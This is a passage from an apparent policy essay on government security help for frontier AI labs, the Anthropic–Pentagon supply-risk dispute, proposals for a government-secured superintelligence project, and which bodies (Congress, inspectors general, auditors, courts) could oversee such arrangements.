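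The evidence for an exclusion this broad is less convincing. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government gave up its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any software supplier could count as a risk. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The Pentagon also skipped procedures the law required before it acted, which the majority treated as a harmless error.

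Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to hear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

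None of this shows that an agency has withheld security help to punish a lab. The White House kept working with Anthropic on the June order and on the company's latest models, and invited it to the August meeting while the Pentagon was excluding it. So a lab can refuse one part of the government and keep good relations with another, at least when its models are among the best in the world, but a smaller lab might not be able to.

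The simplest protection would be to separate the government's security help for Anthropic from its purchases. The Pentagon, like any customer, may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But a foreign state that steals Anthropic's weights harms the country whether or not the Pentagon uses Claude, so the government has no good reason to make security help depend on a weapons contract. In a partnership agreement, the government could promise to continue threat warnings and vetting after a dispute over sales. A civilian agency such as CISA could also provide some of this help, though it would still need the NSA's intelligence.

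### A government-secured project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the company Gladstone AI, argues that protecting the most powerful models will take much more than partnerships. It says the labs' current security could not protect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from China. According to the paper, cheap attacks could disable a datacenter for months, many critical parts come from China, and sites built without strong security may be impossible to upgrade later. The Harrises want the government to deal with these weaknesses before a project depends on the buildings.

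The case for government involvement is strongest if superintelligence is close. A company can't run counterintelligence operations against a foreign state or retaliate for an attack, and it also faces competition. Leaving everything to the labs would also concentrate power, because a few chief executives would control the technology and voters can't remove them.

A government project would concentrate power differently, because the officials who protected the model would be close to deciding what it did, and the government also commands the police, the military and the intelligence agencies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, raises an objection that applies even without a national project. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a list of prohibited AI uses and extra checks for other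 risky ones. The new memorandum bans unlawful surveillance but provides no comparable framework. EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the protections apply to many noncitizens too.

Strict security could make abuses harder to discover. If only twenty people can use a model, a spy has few people to bribe, but there are also few people who might tell a journalist or a member of Congress that officials are misusing it. Hidden rules and sealed rooms also make misuse harder for outsiders to notice. A secure project would therefore need protected ways for staff to complain to somebody outside it, and logs that the people in charge couldn't alter.

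Other countries would also have reasons to object. Allies don't yet know whether they can be among the "trusted partners" who get early access under the unpublished framework, so they can't count on sharing the benefits of a secret project. A rival that saw the United States moving its best models into guarded sites might conclude that it would soon be permanently behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke countermeasures, possibly including sabotage. Strong security would make sabotage harder, but it might persuade the rival to act before the site was finished.

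The dispute is partly about what "government-secured" means. The government could own and guard a building while a lab kept control of the model and Congress limited how it was used, which is closer to Nevo's proposal. It could also take over the research. The security argument supports the first arrangement much better, because guards and counterintelligence officers don't need authority over what a model learns or who uses it. But officials might not stay out of those decisions once the model was in their building.

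Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to oversee the technology, "where it can be seen and questioned". Nguyen wants Congress, rather than the executive alone, to set limits on the use of AI for national security. A civilian regulator would be easier to watch, but it would face the same problem as RAND's regulator, which is that most of the people who can judge a defence against foreign states work for the intelligence agencies.

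### What each overseer could inspect

| Overseer | What it could inspect | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | The unpublished framework, NSPM-11's classified annex, officials and company executives | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change laws and budgets | The White House may resist, and few staff have both clearances and technical skill |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files, partnerships and contracts | Report failures to the agency and Congress | They normally can't enter a private datacenter, and the president can dismiss many of them |
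| Outside auditors | Buildings, logs and staff procedures, if the contracts allow | Refuse to approve the controls | The lab usually pays them, and they rarely see classified intelligence |
| Courts | Evidence in a particular case, sometimes including classified documents | Order disclosure or stop an unlawful act | Somebody needs a right to sue, and judges often defer on security |

Congress has the widest view of the rules and how they are applied. The intelligence committees could ask which labs have signed partnerships with the NSA, what the agencies promised and whether anybody tested the results. They could also compare the public rules with NSPM-11's classified annex, which was due by 3 September. Congress has already improved oversight of software flaws by requiring the intelligence community to report each year on the flaws it discloses. But members depend on the executive branch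 for much of their information, and Horowitz describes a breakdown of trust between Congress and the White House on AI.

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the AI Security Center had passed on urgent warnings or had used a lab's network plans for spying. The Secretary of War can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations of intelligence matters, but has to explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to, because President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

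Auditors could check the machines most directly, since the right contract would let them count disks, read repair logs and try to enter a locked hall. The White House Accord commits its signatories to hiring an auditor, but to check how their models behave. The FTC can also demand company records, and Baker Botts expects the FTC's current investigation of AI companies to compel testimony from executives. That investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it might show that a lab had lied about its security without showing how good the security was.

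Judges can force the government to explain itself only after somebody sues. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in September to obtain the unpublished framework and its legal basis (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, for Semafor). Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read disputed pages in private and order the government to release the parts it has no right to withhold. A lab that gets no help under section 4(c) has a much weaker case, because NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

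Checking whether a particular datacenter could stop a foreign intelligence service is harder. Auditors who can inspect the building don't know the service's latest methods, and an inspector general who may be able to read about those methods normally can't enter the building. Congress could give a small group of auditors clearances, let them test the site against the methods described in classified intelligence, and require them to report to both the lab and the intelligence committees. The public might see only the standard and whether the site had passed.
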